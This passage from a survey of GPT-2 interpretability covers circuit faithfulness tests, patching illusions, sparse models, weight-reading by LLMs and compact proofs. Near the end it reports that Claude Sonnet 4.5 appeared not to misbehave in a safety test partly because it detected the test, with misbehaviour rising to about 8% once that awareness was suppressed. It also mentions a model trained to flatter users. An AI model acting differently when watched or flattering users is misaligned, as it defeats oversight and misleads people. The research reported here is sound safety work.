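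The full method tests every part of an explanation at once. It treats each path from input to output separately, so two components that read the same head can receive its activation from different prompts. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that this often makes the approach intractable. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied it to smaller problems, including induction in a small language model and a model that classifies sequences of brackets.

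A vague explanation can also pass the test. If every detail of the input is supposed to matter to every component, no replacements are allowed, so the model's behaviour can't change. Passing is therefore weak evidence for an explanation that permits few replacements.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Published scores for the 26-head name-prediction circuit range from 74% to 116% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit, changing one detail of the test at a time, to find out why the scores vary.

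The largest problem is that the test doesn't match the claim. Wang and colleagues described a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest test of the original claim. A circuit that matches the full model scores 100%, so a score of 150% is as far off as a score of 50%. The median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

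Smaller details of the test also affected scores. Scores fell when the replacement activations came from individual three-name prompts instead of an average, though this difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. They also fell when the test ignored token positions. Scores rose with the number of prompts in the average and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

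A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. In an invented example, the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.85/2.05, or 90%. Dividing first gives 80% and 500%, which average 290%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on the real prompts as well.

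Scores also varied widely between prompts. With the method held fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts.

The choice of ablation partly determines what a circuit has to do, so Miller and colleagues don't conclude that one ablation is correct. To pass under zero ablation, a circuit must include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, while under mean ablation it only has to determine which name.

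### Which GPT-2 circuits pass formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three strict requirements and two looser ones into statistical tests. They applied them to six published circuits, two of which come from GPT-2 small:

| Test | What a circuit must do | Name prediction | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on about half the prompts | Fail | Fail |
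| Independence | Leave behind a remainder whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as a random one | Fail | Fail |
| Sufficiency | Match the model better than random circuits do | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than a random circuit of the same size | Pass | Pass |

Both circuits outperformed random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, which strengthens the sufficiency result. To test minimality, the researchers added random paths to each circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from those paths. A connection in the original circuit passed if removing it had a larger effect than 90% of these removals. About half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and 20% of those in the name-prediction circuit, could be removed with little effect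 on faithfulness.

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it performs almost as well as the model. The test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored 1% lower on every prompt would fail. Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three strict tests. Of the circuits found in trained models, only two passed any of them, and both were from toy models.

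Shi and colleagues don't consider partial necessity, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, enough to judge a circuit. In their tests, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they removed connections by giving them activations from an altered prompt, but not when they set the activations to zero. Replacing every activation runs the model on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations creates a mixture of two prompts that the model never normally encounters.

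### Benchmarks and their answer keys

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (2025), includes GPT-2 among its models. In one of its tasks, CopyColors, a passage gives the colour of an object and the model must pick that colour from four lettered options.

A benchmark for circuits also needs a definition of a correct circuit, and which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection supplies only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero destroys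 the information and makes the connection seem essential.

ACDC and two other search methods had scored lower on this model for omitting connections like that one, because the answer key assumed zero ablation while all three methods replaced activations or estimated the effect of doing so. Once Miller and colleagues matched the key to the methods and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three found the correct circuits perfectly.

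### Patching that opens a dormant pathway

Replacing a head's whole output may change several kinds of information at once. Researchers therefore sometimes patch a single direction *v* of length 1:

patched activation = a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

where *a* is the original activation and *a′* comes from another input. If this changes the output as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the information along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this conclusion can be wrong.

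Their toy network turns a number *x* into three neuron activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3. The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from neuron 3. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

Suppose the original input is 1 and the other is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines neurons 1 and 2, gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received 5, but neuron 3 hasn't changed. The patch has used the difference in neuron 1 to change neuron 2, which activates a pathway that the network never otherwise uses.

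GPT-2 small's MLPs have plenty of room for this. An MLP has 3,072 activations but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues looked at the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and contributes almost nothing to the name-prediction circuit. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it has a chosen effect. Here the goal was to make the model respond as if the two names had swapped places. They then did the same for the residual stream after layer 8:

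| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

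The MLP direction seems to control nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part of it that has no effect by itself. The residual stream direction has neither problem. It is also close to the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch of this kind therefore doesn't show that training put the information there.

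They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one could, for example, change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they patched the whole MLP. They also showed that ROME's edits often closely resemble changes along one such direction. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers where tracing suggests the fact isn't stored.

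In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider correct also fails one of the tests. In the toy network, this direction is neuron 3, or (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 loses 80% of its effect and fails the test. Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies routinely get much higher figures, such as about 85%.

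The first objection is right about that test. Comparing the patch with one on the whole component is more reliable. In the toy network, replacing neurons 1 and 2 entirely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while replacing neuron 3 gives 5. The objection about 4.2% is weaker. Several components may signal position together, so one of them could have a large real effect on the logits yet rarely change the answer by itself. Patching along a learned direction is a reasonable way to find a candidate, but it needs support from the whole-component comparison and from evidence about what writes and reads the direction.

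### Three heads or 26

Researchers usually search for a circuit without testing every possible one, so they can't be sure that no smaller one would work. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed this doubt for one version of the name task by testing every possible set of heads from a list of 14.

Each test used two prompts that differ only in the repeated name, such as "… John gave a drink to" and "… Mary gave a drink to". GPT-2 small ran on one prompt, with the outputs of some heads at the last token replaced by those from the other prompt. The replacement succeeded if the model then ranked the other prompt's answer above the original one. The tests covered every subset of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. Running all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets on 2,048 prompt pairs took 33.6 million interventions.

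Three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) were enough to change the answer on 90.5% of pairs, just above the chosen threshold of 90%. The best single head changed it on 7.2%, and the best pair of heads on 46.6%. He and colleagues also tried all 10,296 pairs of the model's 144 heads and found none better, so three is the minimum at this threshold. At a threshold of 95%, the best set from the list has four heads.

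This doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit, because the two studies ran different tests. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, so the circuit alone had to reproduce the size of the logit difference. He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and required only that its preference switch, by any margin. The outputs they inserted already contained the results of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, and the name movers could still copy the name. The three heads could therefore switch the answer without being able to produce it alone. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' patching, in which inverting both signals from the S-inhibition heads made the model prefer the wrong name.

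### Other seeds, and the cost of being sure

He and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models with GPT-2 small's design, which Stanford had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. All six models choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Success rate | Median interventions to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
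| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 656 |

In each of the five models, exactly one pair of heads passes the threshold. Head numbers can't be compared across models, because training could have put the same function in any head of a layer, but the layers are more informative. Each pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, whereas GPT-2 small's three are in layers 7 and 8.

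The difference between two heads and three may come from OpenAI's training recipe rather than chance, but the seed alone can also change how many heads are needed. In ten runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in seed, two runs needed one head, four needed two heads, and four needed at least three.

The last column of the table gives the cost of a claim such as "some set of at most three of these heads succeeds more than 90% of the time". He and colleagues keep testing randomly chosen prompt pairs until the evidence is strong enough that the procedure would assert a false claim at most 5% of the time. The cost depends mainly on the gap Δ between the best set's success rate and the threshold. Near a threshold of 90%, their lower bound on the average number of interventions is roughly

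ln(20) × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / Δ² ≈ 0.54 / Δ²

A gap of one percentage point therefore needs at least 5,400 interventions, and a gap of half a point needs at least 21,600. The procedure took about 4 to 19 times the minimum on these models. GPT-2 small needs many interventions because its best set passes the threshold by only half a point.

Studies often just report the success rate on a batch of prompts. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 90%, the typical sampling error is 3 percentage points. When He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported them 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. Their procedure accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 trials on the six models. Its guarantee covers only prompts like the ones sampled, which came from 12 templates.

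A threshold can also make a small change look like a reorganisation. During the last 200,000 training steps of the seed 21 model, the best pair's success rate moved between 93.7% and 96.3%. At a threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient set went from two heads to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

### Whether an explanation is unique

Even a circuit that passes every test may have more than one valid explanation. Makelov and colleagues show, for example, that rotating the toy network's three coordinates makes the misleading direction take over the role of neuron 3 without changing what the network computes. They argue that GPT-2 leaves less freedom to do this, because a similar rotation there would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and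 Toneva, 2026) cites a more general finding by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm, whether researchers start from the algorithm or from the circuit.

Sun and Toneva therefore test only whether two models share an explanation, without saying what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether each variant's internal vectors are closer to those of the model it was made from than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if they always are, and close to 1 if the vectors don't reveal which model a variant was made from.

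They first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Models that sort the list scored an average of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with models that count duplicates. On the name-prediction task, GPT-2 models scored an average of 0.13 with Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier findings that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit and that Pythia uses a different one.

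Two models can therefore use different heads and still count as sharing an explanation. But the method needs a circuit first, to determine which components are safe to alter. If the circuit leaves out something important, the variants may no longer do the task the same way as the original model.

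## What a full inspection would require

A full inspection of GPT-2 could mean reading every number in it, describing every part well enough to reproduce the model's outputs from the descriptions, or proving what the model does on every possible input. Reading the numbers is slow but possible, and it explains almost nothing. Nobody has done either of the other two for any GPT-2 model.

### Reading every number

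Reading one parameter per second without stopping, a person would need 3.9 years to finish GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters and 49 years to finish GPT-2 XL's 1.56 billion. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need 17 years for GPT-2 small and 216 years for GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 small also computes roughly 184 million activations for a single 1,024-token input, which would take 5.8 years to read nonstop at the same rate.

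Someone who read every number in GPT-2 would still know nothing about how the numbers combine. The four matrices of head 9.6 hold 196,608 weights, which would take 55 hours to read at one per second, and the list wouldn't show that the head copies names. Wang and colleagues discovered the copying by multiplying matrices together and running the model. The numbers are easy to access, since a computer uses nearly all of them every time it runs GPT-2.

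### Parts and their combinations

Describing parts means choosing what counts as a part. With heads and neurons, GPT-2 small has 144 + 36,864 = 37,008 of them, and the number of pairs is

37,008 × 37,007 / 2 = 684,777,528

Checking every pair would take 22 years at one pair per second. There are also about 8.4 trillion groups of three. The 144 heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. He and colleagues could test every subset of a set of 14 heads, but each extra head doubles the number of subsets. Testing every subset of all 144 heads would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years at a billion subsets per second.

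Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but testing parts one at a time can miss the ones that do, as the backup heads in the name-prediction task showed.

### The price of describing every part

Writing the descriptions is cheap. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. It also published the number of tokens each step takes, which makes it possible to estimate the cost for other parts at newer prices. The estimate below assumes that:

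- One description takes 963 tokens of input and 30 of output.
- A language model then checks the description on 70 passages, as in EleutherAI's tests. It sees five at a time, so this takes 14 calls, each with 778 tokens of input and 12 of output.
- Input costs $4 per million tokens and output $20, the November 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5 given in Kundu's *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026).
- Finding the passages by running GPT-2 costs nothing, and the language model writes no extra reasoning.

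The cost per part in dollars is then

(963 × 4 + 30 × 20) / 10⁶ + 14 × (778 × 4 + 12 × 20) / 10⁶ ≈ 0.051

| What to describe | Number | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons in GPT-2 small | 37,008 | $1,900 |
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | $15,800 |
| Cao and colleagues' weight components for GPT-2 small | 442,368 | $22,700 |
| Autoencoder features, as in EleutherAI's estimate | 1,500,000 | $77,000 |
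| Single parameters in GPT-2 small | 124,439,808 | $6.4 million |
| Pairs of heads and neurons in GPT-2 small | 684,777,528 | $35 million |

EleutherAI's figure of $8,500 is much lower than $77,000 mainly because it seems to include only one check of five passages per feature. The estimates in the last two rows are the roughest, because a pair or a single weight needs a different kind of prompt. All the figures are probably too low, since Claude Opus 5.5 always does some reasoning, which is billed.

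Even so, a research group could afford to describe every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 XL in 2023, but most of the descriptions were poor. EleutherAI's descriptions of features had similar problems. When a language model wrote new sentences based on them, a significant fraction of the descriptions led to no sentence that activated the feature. One feature in another model, Pythia, was active on unrelated function words and punctuation, and made sense only by its effect on the output, which was to make words like "she" and "her" more likely.

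Reproducing the model's outputs is also much more expensive than describing its parts, because it requires predicting every activation from a description. By EleutherAI's count, predicting one feature's activations on five passages takes about 25,700 input tokens and 74 output tokens, or 10 cents at the prices above. Doing this for every neuron in GPT-2 small would cost about $3,800, twice as much as describing the neurons, and would cover only five passages. Errors in early layers would also affect later layers, as they do when transcoders replace all the MLPs.

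### Models trained to have few weights

Another approach is to train a model with fewer connections to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zero weight has no effect, whatever the input, so most of the accidental connections that clutter an ordinary model can't exist.

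The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was held at its average value. At the same task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code equally well.

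The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string. Working out a circuit like this took about a day. But the four main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of what they connect to remains unexplained.

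Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, which suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error that they hadn't used to find the circuit.

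*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

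In a simplified name task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the two people had different genders, so either name was enough to determine the right pronoun. The full model was also right 81% of the time when the genders matched, so it must have been using the correct name. Many of the circuits relied on the other name and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori also removed nodes by setting them to zero rather than to their average values, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful.

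None of this directly explains GPT-2, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models take far more computation to train than dense models of the same ability. They also trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. The early results are promising, but an explanation of the sparse model would apply to the dense one only to the extent that the two match. Transcoders have the same limitation.

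### Describing single weights

Sparse models have few enough weights to describe one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, found where in a text the sparse model's predictions changed most, and showed those places to a language model. The language model wrote 100 candidate rules, each a short piece of code that picks out positions in a text. For one weight, the best rule was "the current word is *import* or *from*".

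To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. With L₀ for the model's normal loss, L_removed for the loss without the weight, and L_rule for the loss with the weight restored at the rule's positions,

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

They then restored the weight only where the rule did *not* apply and calculated the same quantity, which they call the inverse. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 3.000 and removing the weight raises it to 3.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.001, the recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 3.0095, the inverse is 5%. A weight passed if it had a rule that applied to at most half of all positions, with a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse of at most 25%.

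| Model | Passed on one unseen text | Passed reliably on ten unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the sampled nonzero MLP weights. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which lies between the results of the two tests. The rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

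The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. They mostly test the current token or its neighbours, so a weight that matters only inside an open string would probably fail even if its function were simple. The rules can still be more specific than a description of a neuron. For example, one neuron in the sparse Python model responds to numbers, and different input weights of that neuron have rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

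Of the four models Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, Pythia-70m is the most similar to GPT-2, which they didn't test. If the same 0.4% of GPT-2 small's 56.7 million MLP parameters had a reliable rule, that would be about 227,000 parameters, leaving more than 56 million without one.

Testing them all would take a large but feasible amount of computation. For each weight, the 100 rules need two runs of the model each, and the weight itself needs one more. If the text has 100,000 tokens, each token takes two operations per parameter, and a GPU performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, then each run takes a quarter of a second. Doing 201 runs for each of the 124 million parameters would take about 197 years on one GPU, or ten weeks on 1,000.

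### Language models that read weights as text

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did. Astra named the game that each of four networks had learned to play. Two studies from November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 to test the limits of this ability.

Kundu repeated the experiments with new networks, several attempts each, and untrained networks as a control. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks. It identified the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts from policies with 13,586 weights. It was worse at inferring training data. It was given the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python, one on English and one on Japanese in Roman letters, and it answered "English" in all 15 runs. In every run, it also listed the attention head that Kundu had measured to be copying. Claude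 examined these models by writing code because their weights, 7.1 million per model, would have been too long to read as text.

The largest networks in Kundu's reading tests were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a language model about twice the size of GPT-2 small. In each pair, Kundu had trained one model to flatter the user, and Claude identified it from the weights in all six runs. Choosing between two models is much easier than explaining either, but the result shows that Claude can get useful information from the weights of a model this large.

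Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but did not let it run code. Claude's arithmetic was good. It worked out that one network had trained for only about three steps, and it noticed that another's output weights divided the ten classes into a group of four and a group of six. These groups were the vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10, an image dataset.

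Claude then named the classes from memory. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, it still found the four vehicles but gave them the names CIFAR-10 normally has in those positions, which were all wrong. It also guessed CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed found no sign that Claude had followed a computation from input to output. Most of these tests were single runs, so the failure rates are uncertain. The risk of answering from memory is greater for GPT-2, because a language model has probably been trained on much of the research about it, as Haklay and colleagues found with the name-prediction circuit.

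GPT-2 small has almost 1,000 times as many parameters as Ahmed's networks. In Kundu's measurements, a weight rounded to three decimals took 2.6 to 4.6 tokens, depending on how it was written. Reading all of GPT-2 small once would therefore take 330 to 580 million tokens, split across many prompts, and cost $1,300 to $2,300. The cost is low, but there is no evidence yet that a language model could combine what it had read into an explanation.

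### Proofs about every input

A description that works on a million passages may fail on the next one. A proof would rule this out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much an explanation helps in finding such a proof. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and 8,320 parameters in total, about 1/15,000 as many as GPT-2 small.

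Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a model's weights, and the argument shows that the model's accuracy over all inputs is at least that number. The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it requires the most computation.

The researchers then worked out how the models do the task. The head attends to larger numbers more strongly, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These facts allow shorter proofs. For example, the researchers showed that a model that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more complicated ones.

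| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation, without checking all of those inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The models were equally accurate in all three cases. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes only 16 times less computation than the second, and the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower.

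Much of the loss comes from small parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out. In the table of attention scores, one direction is about 620 times as large as the next, so it describes the head's behaviour well. The rest looks like noise and normally does little harm, but without an explanation of it, a proof has to assume it always does as much harm as possible.

This gets worse when matrices are multiplied together. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case error in the attention scores was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. More layers would add to the problem. Suppose an error of 0.01 in a logit stays the same size through 12 layers, but we can prove only that each layer at most doubles it. The proof then has to allow for an error of about 41, far more than the 2.74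 by which " Mary" leads " John" in the milk prompt.

The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a model could be well understood in practice and still have no short proof. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) instead proposes using compact proofs to compare explanations. It treats a tighter bound as a sign of accuracy and a shorter proof as a sign of simplicity.

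GPT-2 has too many possible inputs to check them all. There are 6.4 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts of only four tokens. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do, such as "output the largest number". The instruction "predict the next word on a web page" is not exact enough.

Proofs about a narrow set of prompts are much easier. The name task has 297,000 prompts with 15 sentence templates, 100 names, both name orders, and a fixed place and object. Running GPT-2 small on all of them would show its exact accuracy on that set, but would not explain how it chooses a name.

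### Whether completeness is a sensible aim

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete explanations in 2025. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), the team writes that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", and that partial understanding has already been useful. One example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, partly because it detected that it was being tested. Without needing to know how the rest of the model worked, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

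The team also draws on its own research on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, often trying to reduce reconstruction error, but found it hard to tell how much a smaller error mattered. It learned more from trying to use the features. For example, it expected classifiers built on the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first. It considers GPT-2 small too different from current models to be a good default subject, because a discovery might apply only to that model.

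Nanda had already described a more modest goal in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. The interview's summary suggests that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could be enough if other safety methods cover the gaps. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. This objection is weaker for GPT-2 small, which is about half a gigabyte, but a model's size is only a rough guide to the length of its explanation.

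Leo Gao, who led the research on sparse models at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. A method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working on future models without warning.

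Gao also argues that complete understanding is a specific enough goal to measure progress towards. Researchers can replace activations with ones predicted from descriptions, or test a circuit with causal scrubbing, and measure how much worse the model performs. Gao says every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as room for progress and proposes building an interpretable GPT-1 first, then applying the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2. The first model would already be almost as large as GPT-2 small. It would also be a new model trained to be readable, and Gao only guesses that the methods will extend to existing models.

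A reply to Gao's post argues that the goal is unattainable even for one question at a time, because being certain of an answer would require ruling out every hidden mechanism elsewhere in the model that could change it. The reply cites self-repair and negative heads, both well documented in GPT-2 small, as reasons this is hard in practice. It still supports much of the research Gao wants, because that research may produce new tools. Google DeepMind's team also says ambitious work should continue, and accepts that its own preference for quick results could cause it to miss some breakthroughs.

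The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort complete explanations deserve. The pragmatic side has better evidence that partial understanding is useful now, but that doesn't show a complete explanation of a small model is impossible. Gao's side has explained a few circuits in unusual detail, in models built to make that easier. An interpretable model the size of GPT-1 that passed the strict tests would greatly strengthen Gao's case, but nobody has built one yet.
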